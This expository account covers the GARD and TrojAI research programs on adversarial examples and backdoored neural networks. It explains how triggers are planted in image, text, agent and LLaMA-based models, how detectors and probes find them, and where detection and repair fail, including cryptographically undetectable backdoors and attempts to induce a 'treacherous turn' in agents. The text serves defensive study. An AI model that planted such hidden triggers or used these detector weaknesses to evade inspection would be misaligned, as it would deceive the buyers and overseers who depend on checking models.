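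MITRE contributed APRICOT, a collection of photographs showing printed patches, designed to confuse object detectors, in real surroundings. The photographs are realistic, but a printed patch can't be adapted to a new defense. To address this, MITRE made Dynamic APRICOT, which has photographs of green boards instead, along with measurements of the lighting. A tester designs a patch against a particular defense, and the software inserts it into the photograph as if someone had printed it and placed it there.

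Google's researchers wrote teaching material that included what DARPA (2021) called "test dummies", defenses that represent common ideas and are known to be broken. Students practice by finding the faults. This was probably the part of GARD that best fitted the lesson of the thirteen defenses, since Armory can repeat a published attack thousands of times but a person has to devise a better one.

### What the tests found

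For each test, the program gave the teams a model and a simple defense as a starting point. The defense was usually compression, which discards fine detail in an image, video or sound recording and may discard the attacker's changes with it. The table shows some results from Armory's *Scenarios*.

| Task | Attack | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | With compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
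| Classify aerial images into 45 types of scene | One faint pattern added to every image | 93% | 6% | 40% |
| The same | One patch, covering at most a quarter of the image | 93% | 23% | 21% |
| Recognize what people are doing in a video | A border covering 10% of each frame | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| Classify land areas from radar and optical images | A patch on 5% of the optical image | 58% | 0% | 0% |

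Compression helped against the faint pattern. By DARPA's main formula, it scored (40 − 6) / (93 − 6), or about 0.39, above DARPA's first-phase target of 0.3. But the testers had calculated the pattern using the model without compression, and an attacker who knew about the compression could have taken it into account. Even a crude defense can therefore meet a numerical target if the attack is not adapted to it. Armory's plans for testing the teams' own defenses did include adaptive attacks.

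The Dynamic APRICOT test used images of 15 scenes, with boards of three shapes photographed at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. The attacker had to make the detector label the patch itself as a chosen object. According to Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks succeeded 99 percent of the time in a test of size 100, with or without compression. The weaker attack succeeded 56 percent of the time without compression and 61 percent with it.

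In the land-classification test, a patch on either the radar or the optical image alone reduced accuracy to zero, although DARPA had hoped that systems with several sensors would be harder to fool. A second sensor helped more in the simulated overhead view covered by Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*. That test scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether a detector finds the right objects in the right places. A patch cut the score of a detector that used only color images from 0.60 to 0.04 and raised the number of nonexistent objects it reported from about 4 to 54 per image. For a detector that also used depth measurements, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.19. The test had only 15 images.

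These results show how weak the starting point was, but they don't show how good GARD's own defenses became. Intel Labs has released the code and trained weights for the defenses it and Georgia Tech submitted, so outsiders can at least test those. Draper said in 2023 that he did not expect anyone to find a defense that would be "perfect forever". He also thought practice was still ahead of theory. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, but nobody could yet do anything similar for a neural network.

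### After DARPA left

In March 2024, Matt Turek announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which was formed in 2022 to speed up the department's use of AI. Turek, who had managed XAI, was now deputy director of the DARPA office in charge of GARD. He called GARD's defenses state-of-the-art in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, but the article gives no scores, so it does not show whether any team reached DARPA's final target of 0.95. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending.

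Draper had hoped that a community of volunteers and companies, led by IBM and Two Six, would keep the tools going. The Toolbox has done fairly well. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counts 1.9 million downloads, some by automated systems, and lists a July 2025 version as the latest. Developers were still changing the code in December 2025, according to *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. But releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists a vulnerability in versions up to the July 2025 one, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. One component loads model weight files without the setting that restricts what they can contain, so a doctored file could run an attacker's code on the tester's computer.

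Armory has fewer users than the Toolbox. Its original code has not changed since January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and Two Six now directs people to a successor, armory-library, which it developed with DARPA and US Army funding. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, three people made all 73 changes to the successor in the latest year covered, and it had 61 downloads in a month; the Toolbox had almost 28,000 in 30 days. The Army contract suggests that the military still has a use for Armory, but it has not attracted the large outside community that Draper wanted.

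### Image classifiers in 2025 and 2026

No defense is satisfactory in every respect, and the two main defenses of 2019 still have much the same faults. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, from May 2026, says that adversarial training is robust in practice but is hard to apply to large models, doesn't protect against kinds of attack not used in training, and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Randomized smoothing requires a lot of computing and usually guarantees robustness only to changes smaller than some that people would fail to notice.

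Defenses against patches are also unreliable. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defenses against 13 attacks on 11 object detectors. The defenses had trouble with patches designed to look natural. Adaptive attacks could also substantially bypass them, though defenses that used complex or partly random models held up better. How well the detector still recognized the object under attack was a more informative measure of a defense than how accurately the defense located the patch, which researchers had often used. Training on a new collection of patches improved the main defenses by about 15 percent on average.

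*REAP* (2023), a large and more realistic test of patches, found that existing attacks failed on most images, although they succeeded almost 100 percent of the time on simpler tests. Dynamic APRICOT's 99 percent may partly reflect an easier task, since making a detector see something in a patch is probably simpler than making it misread a real object nearby. REAP's result offers car manufacturers only limited reassurance, because an attacker whose patch fails on most signs can choose one where it works.

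Defenses for language models face the same problem. *CausalArmor* (2026) reports that attackers who adapt to their target can defeat simple prompt-based defenses.

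## How TrojAI tested detectors of hidden backdoors, from 2019

IARPA presented TrojAI to researchers in the same month that DARPA opened GARD to proposals. TrojAI dealt with attackers who alter the model itself, rather than its inputs as in GARD. The problem goes back to an experiment at New York University in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a trojan in a network that read traffic signs (*BadNets*, 2017).

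A customer might design a network to read road signs and, because training is expensive, hire a cloud company to train it. The company sends back the weights, and she accepts them if the network correctly reads enough photographs that she has kept to herself. A dishonest company can make the network misread stop signs that have a yellow sticky note on them by adding mislabeled pictures of such signs to the training data. Training then finds weights that read ordinary signs correctly but give the wrong answer when the note is present. This leaves her design unchanged, whereas she would notice if the company added a second network to detect the note and override the first one's answer.

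Gu and colleagues found that triggers such as a yellow note worked reliably, while accuracy on signs without a trigger fell by less than 1 percent. They then retrained a trojaned network to read Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The retrained network was 25 percent less accurate, on average, when the image contained the trigger, so the trojan had at least partly survived. They hoped their work would lead to tools for inspecting networks, like those programmers use to check software.

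### The teams and their task

IARPA held its proposers' day on February 26, 2019, published the solicitation on May 2 and accepted proposals until July 25. Research began in 2020. The second phase, which began in 2022, covered more kinds of models and added mitigation, which means removing a trojan while keeping the model useful.

IARPA lists four lead organizations, three of which worked with universities. The chip designer Arm worked with the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Peraton, a government contractor, worked with Purdue University, the University of Massachusetts and Indiana University Bloomington. SRI International worked with Boston University and Stony Brook University. The fourth lead organization was the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley. The program also had four groups of testers. The group at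 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the test server and leaderboard.

The teams had to inspect finished models because a buyer may never see the training data. Apart from some limited work, the program left the search for doctored training examples to others. Another reason for focusing on models, according to Reese and colleagues, is that methods for inspecting a model can also show how it works inside.

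### One round, step by step

For the first round, in June 2020, the testers prepared 1,200 image classifiers. They made the training pictures by pasting objects such as traffic signs onto backgrounds such as street scenes. To plant a trojan, they added a colored polygon to some pictures and changed those pictures' labels. They trained each network from different random starting weights so the networks would not be too similar.

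The testers tried to keep detectors from passing for the wrong reasons. They required the networks to be highly accurate, because if the trojaned networks had been less accurate than the clean ones, a detector could have picked them out by their ordinary mistakes. They also made the networks fairly resistant to adversarial examples, because a patch that makes a clean network misclassify an image looks much like a trigger. They often put polygons on other classes of object without changing the labels, so that a network had to learn "polygon on a stop sign" and not just "polygon".

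Over the whole program, the testers released 19,264 models or used them to test detectors. About half were trojaned. They trained another 28,235 that they did not use, because they were spares, were not accurate enough, or had trojans that did not work often enough, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). NIST offers these unused models to anyone who wants them. Even with these precautions, false alarms remained a problem throughout, partly because some clean networks had weaknesses that worked like triggers although nobody had planted them.

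The testers published 1,000 of the June 2020 networks, marked to show which had trojans, and kept the other 200 secret. The research teams used the published networks to build their detectors, then packaged each detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and the other software it needs. NIST ran these containers on the secret networks and posted the results (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*).

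NIST's server checked for new containers about every ten minutes. It ran each one in a virtual machine, a simulated computer cut off from the internet and from other teams' programs. For each secret model, the detector had to output an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the model had a trojan. The server then calculated the scores, updated the leaderboard and sent the team its logs. Teams could submit again after roughly 12 hours. They also had a small practice set to debug their software.

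NIST withheld the secret models from the teams because researchers might have studied them by hand, and IARPA wanted software that worked without human help. Teams could submit repeatedly, so they could keep adjusting a detector until it did well on the particular models behind the leaderboard, without getting better at finding trojans in general. The testers therefore ranked the teams on 100 of the 200 secret models and used the other 100 to check for this.

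Later rounds provided fewer examples. In some of them, the researchers got only one clean model and one trojaned model to learn from.

### From traffic signs to language models

The image rounds continued with triggers that were harder to find. Some polygons worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture or in one color. Other triggers were filters like those on Instagram, which could, for example, give the whole picture a sepia tint. A network could contain up to four triggers.

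In 2021 the testers moved on to text models that judged whether a review was positive, picked out names or answered questions about a passage. The triggers were words or short phrases. In 2022 they added object detectors, where an attacker could do more than change a label. In one of their examples, a patch on a zebra made the detector miss that animal, though it still found the rest of the herd.

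The first malware round, in December 2022, used networks that classified PDF files as safe or malicious based on 135 numbers describing each file, such as its page count. The testers gave some safe files a chosen combination of these values without changing their labels. The network learned to associate the combination with safety, so an attacker could get a malicious file classified as safe by giving it the same combination. Later rounds covered Android apps and network traffic.

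In 2023 the testers turned to agents, which choose a series of actions. One agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. During part of its training, the testers altered the numbers that described its surroundings and rewarded it for entering the lava. A real attacker might not be able to tamper with an agent's sensors like this, so the next round used a trigger that could occur naturally: five lava squares in the shape of a cross.

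The testers also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", which the private donors of 2015 had worried about. Nick Bostrom had described this behavior, in which an AI system behaves well as long as people can stop it and pursues its own goal once they can't. The testers trained agents in simple environments where such a turn would earn more reward. None of the agents developed the behavior, although the testers could easily plant it on purpose. Because the environments were so simple, these results are weak evidence about what a more capable system would learn.

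Large language models became practical to test after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. In the first round that used them, in April 2024, the testers trained models to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed text. These trojans were easy to notice. If the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given only the word "mercury" would supply the other two. The testers then trained models to respond less predictably. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly but then advertised a related fictional product, in wording that varied between answers.

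### Why the scoring changed

The testers first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes a detector more the surer it is of a wrong answer. If a detector assigns probability q to the right answer for a model, the penalty is −ln(q). The detector's score is its average penalty over all the models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69.

Suppose a detector is right about nine models in ten and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Each right answer receives a penalty of 0.01 and the wrong one receives 4.61, so the average is 0.47. If the team caps the probability at 0.8, the detector makes the same mistake, but its average penalty falls to 0.36. The teams soon discovered such tricks and spent much of their time adjusting probabilities instead of finding trojans.

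The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so capping its probabilities no longer helps. In the August 2020 round, Indiana's detector ranked models clearly better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71, but its probabilities gave a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time.

However, ROC-AUC does not measure whether a detector's probabilities are accurate, which matters to a buyer. A detector that gives every clean model a 0.01 probability of being trojaned and every trojaned model 0.02 has a perfect ROC-AUC, but a buyer with a single model to check would see 0.02 and probably conclude that it was safe. Cross-entropy penalizes such low probabilities for trojaned models, which is a good reason to report both numbers, as the leaderboard did.

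### Weight analysis

Some detectors look for statistical traces of a trojan in a model's weights, without running the model. The researchers in San Diego used a trace in the last layer of many image classifiers. In that layer, each class has its own weights, which set how strongly each feature the network has found counts toward that class. Normally, only a few features should count toward "speed limit sign". For a trigger to make the network classify pictures of every kind as speed limit signs, a much wider range of features must count toward that class, so it tends to end up with large positive weights.

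Suppose a network has five classes, and their weights add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.8. Dixon's Q-test, which the researchers used, divides the gap between the suspicious number and its nearest neighbor by the range of all the numbers:

(5.8 − 2.2) / (5.8 − 1.9) = 0.92.

For five numbers, a result above 0.71 is usually enough to call the largest an outlier, so the class with the sum of 5.8 is probably the attacker's target.

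ICSI's detector made fewer assumptions about where the trace would be. For the layers of each published model, ICSI calculated many statistics, including the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and singular values, which measure how much a layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics to tell clean models from trojaned ones. Once trained, the classifier took about ten minutes to evaluate all the models in the first lava round, but 34 hours for a round of object detectors, where ICSI used far more statistics.

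An even simpler method looked for the individual weights that best separated the two groups. But the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections moves the weights without changing the network's outputs, so the hundredth weight in one network may have nothing to do with the hundredth in another.

Reese and colleagues report that sorting the weights by size largely solved this for networks with random starting weights. For networks that read digits, taken from a separate competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting made the detector worse for one TrojAI round in which the networks had started from published models. Those networks' weights already lined up with one another, so sorting destroyed information about their positions. For one type of network, the ROC-AUC fell from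 1.0 to 0.80.

Weight analysis doesn't require running the model on photographs or text, so nearly the same program can check a sign reader or a malware filter. But it needs many labeled examples of clean and trojaned models, and ICSI found that it worked less well as models got larger. It also produces only a probability and doesn't identify the trigger, which a supplier accused of sabotage could reasonably ask to see.

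### Trigger inversion

The other main family of detectors tries to reconstruct the trigger. Many of these methods build on *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, which relies on the fact that a trojan creates a shortcut. An attacker has to change a lot of pixels to make a clean network classify every picture as a speed limit sign, but a small yellow square is enough in a trojaned network.

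The method describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives a color for each pixel, and a mask m, which determines how much of that color to apply. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

The pattern replaces the pixels of the original picture x where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. For a yellow patch of 4 by 5 pixels, the mask is 1 at those 20 pixels and 0 everywhere else, so the mask's size, which is the sum of its values, is 20.

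For each class t, the computer then looks for the smallest mask that sends pictures of all the other classes to t:

min over m and Δ of Σ L(f(x′), t) + λ × |m|.

Here, f is the network, L measures how far its answer is from t, the sum runs over a set of clean pictures, and |m| is the size of the mask. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the mask and the pattern instead of the network's weights. The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a larger mask. If λ is too high, the search settles on a tiny mask that does not change the network's answers. If it is too low, the mask grows until it covers most of the picture, and a mask that large would change a clean network's answers too. The program therefore adjusts λ during the search, aiming for a small mask that still changes the answer for about 99 percent of the pictures.

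The result is one mask for each class, and the remaining question is whether any of them is suspiciously small. Suppose a network has ten classes and the masks have sizes of 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 3, 6, 11 and 79, and their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 3.5. The anomaly index of the last mask is

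|20 − 99| / (1.4826 × 3.5) ≈ 15.

The factor 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the numbers follow a bell curve. A mask with an index above 2 counts as an outlier, so the tenth class is almost certainly the target of a trojan. The mask of 110 has an index of 2.1, but the method excludes it because only an unusually small mask is a sign of a shortcut.

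Using medians keeps the trojan's small mask from obscuring the trojan. That mask lowers the mean to 91.7 and raises the standard deviation to about 25, so it would be less than three standard deviations from the mean. Real margins can be much narrower than in this example. In a sample run on a trojaned sign reader, the median mask size was 64 and the target's mask size was 16, which gave an index of 3.7.

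TrojAI's triggers were often designed to defeat this kind of search. If a polygon changes only stop signs into speed limit signs, a search that uses pictures of every class may miss it. The detector then has to try each ordered pair of classes, which means 90 searches instead of 10 for a network with ten classes. Purdue's K-Arm method ran each search briefly, then spent more time on those in which the mask was small or shrinking quickly. It took 62 to 99 percent less time than two well-known methods that searched for every class in full.

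The problem was worse for object detectors, because the computer also had to choose among many objects and possible positions in each picture. Older methods took 50 hours on average to check one model, but the testers allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, another of Purdue's methods, started with many possible targets, dropped the unpromising ones as it went, and finished in a few hundred seconds.

Filters require a different kind of search because a sepia tint changes every pixel, so its mask can't be small. UNICORN, a later method, also searches for a way to transform the picture so that the trigger becomes a simple substitution. This covers more kinds of trigger, but allowing more kinds of change also makes a detector more likely to find one that fools a clean network.

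### Searching for words

Text is harder to search for triggers than pictures because a computer can't change a word gradually, the way it can make a pixel slightly yellower, and check whether each change helps. PICCOLO, which Purdue used in the text rounds, avoids this problem by treating the unknown trigger word as a mixture of words.

A language model represents each word by a list of numbers. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "good" with the numbers (1, 0), "table" with (0, 1) and "velvet" with (2, 3). PICCOLO gives each word a probability, say 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and feeds the model their weighted average:

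0.2 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.7 × (2, 3) = (1.6, 2.2).

No real word has these numbers, but the computer can now calculate whether slightly raising the probability of "velvet" would bring the model closer to the wrong answer, and adjust the probabilities step by step. Real models first cut words into pieces called tokens. This cutting has no in-between values either, so PICCOLO replaces it with an equivalent series of multiplications.

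A trigger phrase may be several words long, and the search may find only some of them, which might not set off the trojan by themselves. PICCOLO therefore takes the most likely trigger words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. If it is, PICCOLO reports a trojan, even if it hasn't found a working trigger. In tests on 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9. It also came first in two of the 2021 text rounds.

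For large language models, Purdue's researchers searched for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. If a model has learned to produce a certain sentence whenever the trigger appears, the first word of that sentence makes the second very likely, even after an ordinary prompt. Their method, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and looks for one after which the model keeps predicting the next token with high confidence. It scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round.

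That round had only 12 secret models. If six of them had trojans, a random ranking would put all six above the clean models about once in 924 attempts, so BAIT's success was very unlikely to be luck. But the trojans in that round produced fixed text, which is what BAIT searches for. It should work less well on a model that writes a different advertisement each time.

### Scores by round

The table shows the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each family of methods in their detection chapters. Some of the weight-analysis scores may not come from the secret models, so small differences between the columns mean little.

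| Round | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 (Purdue) | — |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 (Purdue) | — |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 (Purdue) | — |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.93 (SRI) | — |
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 0.95 (Indiana) | — |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 (Purdue) | — |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 0.92 (Purdue) | — |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 (Purdue) | — |
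| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 (Purdue) | 0.77 (SRI) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 (Purdue) | 0.96 (individual weights) |
| Images, September 2022 | 0.86 (SRI) | 0.99 (individual weights) |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | — | 0.99 (ICSI) |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 (Purdue) | 0.75 (ICSI) |
| Lava grid, July 2023 | 1.00 (SRI) | 1.00 (individual weights) |
| Question answering, August 2023 | — | 0.97 (individual weights) |
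| Random lava grid, August 2023 | 1.00 (SRI) | 0.95 (ICSI) |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 (SRI) | 0.99 (ICSI) |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 (SRI) | 0.72 (ICSI) |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 (Purdue, SRI) | — |

The best detectors scored above 0.9 in every round but one. Scores hardly rose in the first two years, but the testers kept making the trojans harder to find or changing the type of model, so researchers had to improve their detectors just to maintain their scores.

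Neither family of methods was consistently better. Weight analysis did very well on the image classifiers of September 2022, probably because many of them started from the same published models. It did badly on the object detectors of February 2023, which varied more in their design and training data. The method based on individual weights scored between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing, while ODSCAN scored 0.93.

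SRI's detector for the lava grids measured how small changes in what an agent saw affected its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Its score is in the middle column, although it did not reconstruct a trigger. Lava ahead counted against moving forward for a clean agent, but not for the trojaned agent in the example that Reese and colleagues give. SRI built the detector for the first lava round, and it scored 0.98 in the next round without adjustment. This is better evidence that the method is general than a high score in a single round.

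The network-traffic round was the exception, with scores just above 0.7. The researchers had only 48 published models to learn from, and the networks were much larger than those in the PDF round, either of which could explain the poor results.

A detector that scores 0.9 in TrojAI could still give a buyer mostly false alarms, because about half of TrojAI's models had trojans and the share among real models is probably tiny. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 models on a public website have trojans, and that a detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 10 percent of the clean ones. These error rates are compatible with a ROC-AUC of 0.9. The detector would find nine of the trojans and raise 999 false alarms, so the buyer would need a way to check each alarm. A reconstructed trigger helps, because the buyer can put it on new pictures and see whether the model's answers change.

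## What TrojAI found and could not solve, 2022–2026

Even a reconstructed trigger that works on new pictures may exploit a weakness nobody planted, so it does not prove sabotage. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans". For example, a network trained on pictures in which most cows stand on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

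An enemy can also use a natural trojan. If the satellite photographs used to train a network often show soccer fields near schools but seldom on military bases, an army could disguise a base from the network by building a soccer field on it.

To find models that might have natural trojans, TrojAI's testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. They had often received more adversarial training than other clean models, although the testers had used that training partly to reduce false alarms. In the sentiment round of March 2021, half had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of the round's 11 datasets. These patterns did not hold in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms.

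The testers then searched for natural trojans in the image classifiers of September 2022. They used a computer to design patches that changed the answers of both clean and trojaned networks. The small patches covered 5 to 15 percent of a traffic sign, about as much as the planted triggers did. In trojaned networks, the search sometimes found the planted trigger by accident. Apart from those cases, clean and trojaned networks were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch worked more than 80 percent of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked.

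Reese and colleagues write that natural trojans often led to false alarms, but this experiment supports only the weaker claim that clean networks have such weaknesses, though milder ones than an attacker would plant. The testers did not show that the networks with the worst weaknesses were the ones that detectors wrongly flagged.

They also developed a way to measure natural trojans in satellite photographs. It compares a network's error rate p on n photographs that have some irrelevant property with its error rate p′ on n′ photographs that lack it:

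z = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)],

where p\* is the error rate for both groups together. If the network misclassifies 300 of 1,000 cloudy photographs and 200 of 1,000 clear ones, z is about 5.2, far more than chance would normally produce. For photographs of military facilities, the testers found a z-score of 14.3, ignoring the sign, between those taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and the rest. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, but a score this high is unlikely to be luck. It might still have little to do with the hour, because the photographs taken then may show different places.

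### Detectors that learned the round

A detector overfits if it learns peculiarities of the published models that have nothing to do with trojans in general. Three of the Purdue team's early detectors overfit in February 2021, doing very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones. The team's next detector did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, and beat the round's target.

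The submitted detectors that the testers examined from that round did about as well on secret models kept off the leaderboard as on the models used to score it, so repeated submissions had apparently not distorted the ranking.

Detectors were less successful on rounds other than the one they were built for. The testers ran each detector from three image rounds on the models from all three. San Diego's detector for December 2020 did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Purdue's detectors became more general over time. Some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August models and passably on the December ones.

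These were all image classifiers. Adapting a detector to another kind of model took the teams a lot of work, even when they kept the same basic idea. According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors still worked with a new network design or a new source of training data but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the kind of trigger. A buyer may not know any of these, all of which a dishonest supplier can choose.

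Researchers have made some progress on detecting backdoors across different language tasks. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TABDet, which converts the outputs of models for different tasks into a common form so that one detector can handle them all. TABDet did better than detectors built for a single task.

Another approach does not learn from other models. Some TrojAI researchers trained several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then measured how much the students differed from it. They differed more when the model was trojaned, probably because they had copied its ordinary behavior but not the trojan. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for a buyer with few examples.

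### Probes inside language models

The testers also examined whether a language model's internal activity reveals that a trojan is about to act. They studied 40 models trained for the April 2024 round, in which a fixed phrase made the model output a fixed text. For each trojan, they inserted the trigger into half of a set of questions and recorded the model's activations at the last token of each question, at the input and after each of the 32 layers.

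From these numbers they built a linear probe, a very simple classifier. Let a be the average of the recorded numbers when the trojan acted, and b the average when it did not. For a new question with numbers h, the probe's score is

(a − b) · h.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 2), so a − b = (2, −1). A question that produces (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4, and one that produces (1, 1.5) scores 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The trojan is more likely to act on the first question.

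A probe could do well by detecting only the last word of the trigger. To rule this out, the testers ran a second version in which the clean questions also ended with that word, such as "thermometer" for the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Probes at the input then did no better than guessing, but scores rose over the first few layers and leveled off after about the fourth. By then the model had evidently combined the words into a representation that distinguished the full trigger.

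The testers took the best layer for each trojan, and the average ROC-AUC was 0.935. This slightly overstates performance, because they chose the layer using the same questions that they used for the score. The average was 0.998 when they had trained the model to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when they had trained it to give the response at any later point. One likely reason is that a model must already have prepared the first word of the planted text if it is about to write it, but may not have done so if the text can come later.

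A buyer could not use these probes to find an unknown trojan, because building a probe requires questions that set the trojan off, and a buyer who had those would already know about it. The testers built a separate probe for every trojan, so their results are not evidence that a probe for one trojan would recognize another. If an operator knew that a model had a particular trojan, a probe could still warn them when somebody used the trigger.

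Sparse autoencoders do not need examples of the trigger, so they could in principle help with unknown trojans. The testers tried them on language models but could not find a feature that corresponded to the trojan.

### Trojans that work only sometimes

The testers excluded models from the official rounds if their trojans often failed, but an attacker may accept an unreliable trojan. A trojan that works one time in ten is unlikely to get a particular car past a particular stop sign, but an attacker who can try it 20 times has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. A weak trojan may also need fewer doctored training examples.

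The testers therefore ran the teams' detectors on some of the models they had left out. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a trojan had to score above 0.75 to be included, on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the model's answers matched the planted ones. Most of the weak trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors found them nearly as well as the stronger ones, with a median loss in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

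The results for the language models of April 2024 were much worse. Official models in that round had trojans that worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers found 12 models whose trojans fell short of that, and used them to test the best detector from each of the four teams that had scored a perfect 1.0. The scores varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing.

Twelve models are too few for an accurate estimate, since misranking one can lower the score by about 0.1. But the result fits how some of the detectors work. BAIT, for example, looks for a response that the model has memorized almost word for word, and a model with a weak trojan may not have memorized it that closely. A perfect score on reliable trojans is therefore poor evidence that a detector can find weak ones.

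### Removing a trojan

A buyer who suspects that an expensive model contains a trojan may want to repair it rather than discard it. Peraton's team developed a repair method called Selective Amnesia, or SEAM, which does not require knowing the trigger. The buyer first retrains the network on a few clean pictures with random labels, so that a stop sign might be labeled "yield". This makes the network forget both how to classify signs and the trojan. She then restores its ability to classify signs by retraining it on a small set of correctly labeled pictures. These pictures do not contain the trigger, so they do not teach the network the trojan again.

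It is hard to decide how much the network should forget. A network that had lost everything could not be retrained on a small set of pictures, so the first step must preserve some of what the network learned, and it may preserve traces of the trojan too.

The testers scored repairs by a measure called fidelity. Let A₀ and A₁ be the trojan's attack success rate before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ the model's accuracy on clean inputs before and after. Then

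fidelity = [(A₀ − A₁) / A₀] × (C₁ / C₀).

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying the two factors gives a low score to a repair that removes the trojan by ruining the model. For a clean model, the testers set the first factor to 1, so only a loss of accuracy lowers the score.

Some repairs of image classifiers did well by this measure. In the June 2024 round, removing suspicious weights scored 0.52, while a method from SRI scored 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures). SRI's method corrected the network's activity on each new picture by comparing it with the activity on 300 reference pictures, but the trojans still worked about 7 percent of the time.

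Language models were much harder to repair. The table shows three entries from the October 2024 round, as the leaderboard stood that December. The testers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure what the models could still do.

| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU score | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers' example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
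| Lowest attack success rate | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The entry that suppressed the trojans most left the models doing no better than guessing on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers. The best fidelity was 0.52, only slightly above the roughly 0.43 that a program would have scored by doing nothing. Such a program scores 0 on a trojaned model and 1 on a clean one, and the leaderboard's averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean.

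Testers also need to know the trigger to calculate fidelity, because they use it to measure the attack success rate. A buyer who repairs a model with an unknown trojan cannot make this measurement. Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method is guaranteed to remove a trojan completely without harming the model.

### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Better detectors may not be enough, because some trojans could be undetectable in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses ideas from cryptography to prove this for certain attacks.

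Their more general attack uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The attacker builds this signature check into the model. If an input contains a message with a valid signature, perhaps hidden in faint changes to the pixels, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs and observe the answers would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. If one string in 2¹²⁸ is valid, finding one by trying a trillion strings a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

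This attack works for any model, but a buyer who can examine the model's calculations might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues also devised attacks that a buyer could not detect even with the weights and training data. These apply to a narrower class of learning methods, based on random features. Such a method first puts each input through randomly chosen calculations, then learns how to combine the results. The attacker uses the agreed method and data but secretly manipulates the random choices.

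The proofs assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer. They do not show that every trojan is undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many that the testers had planted with doctored training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) is about the difference between these trojans and cryptographic ones. But a buyer does not know which kind an attacker might have used, so a detector that finds nothing cannot rule out a cryptographic trojan.

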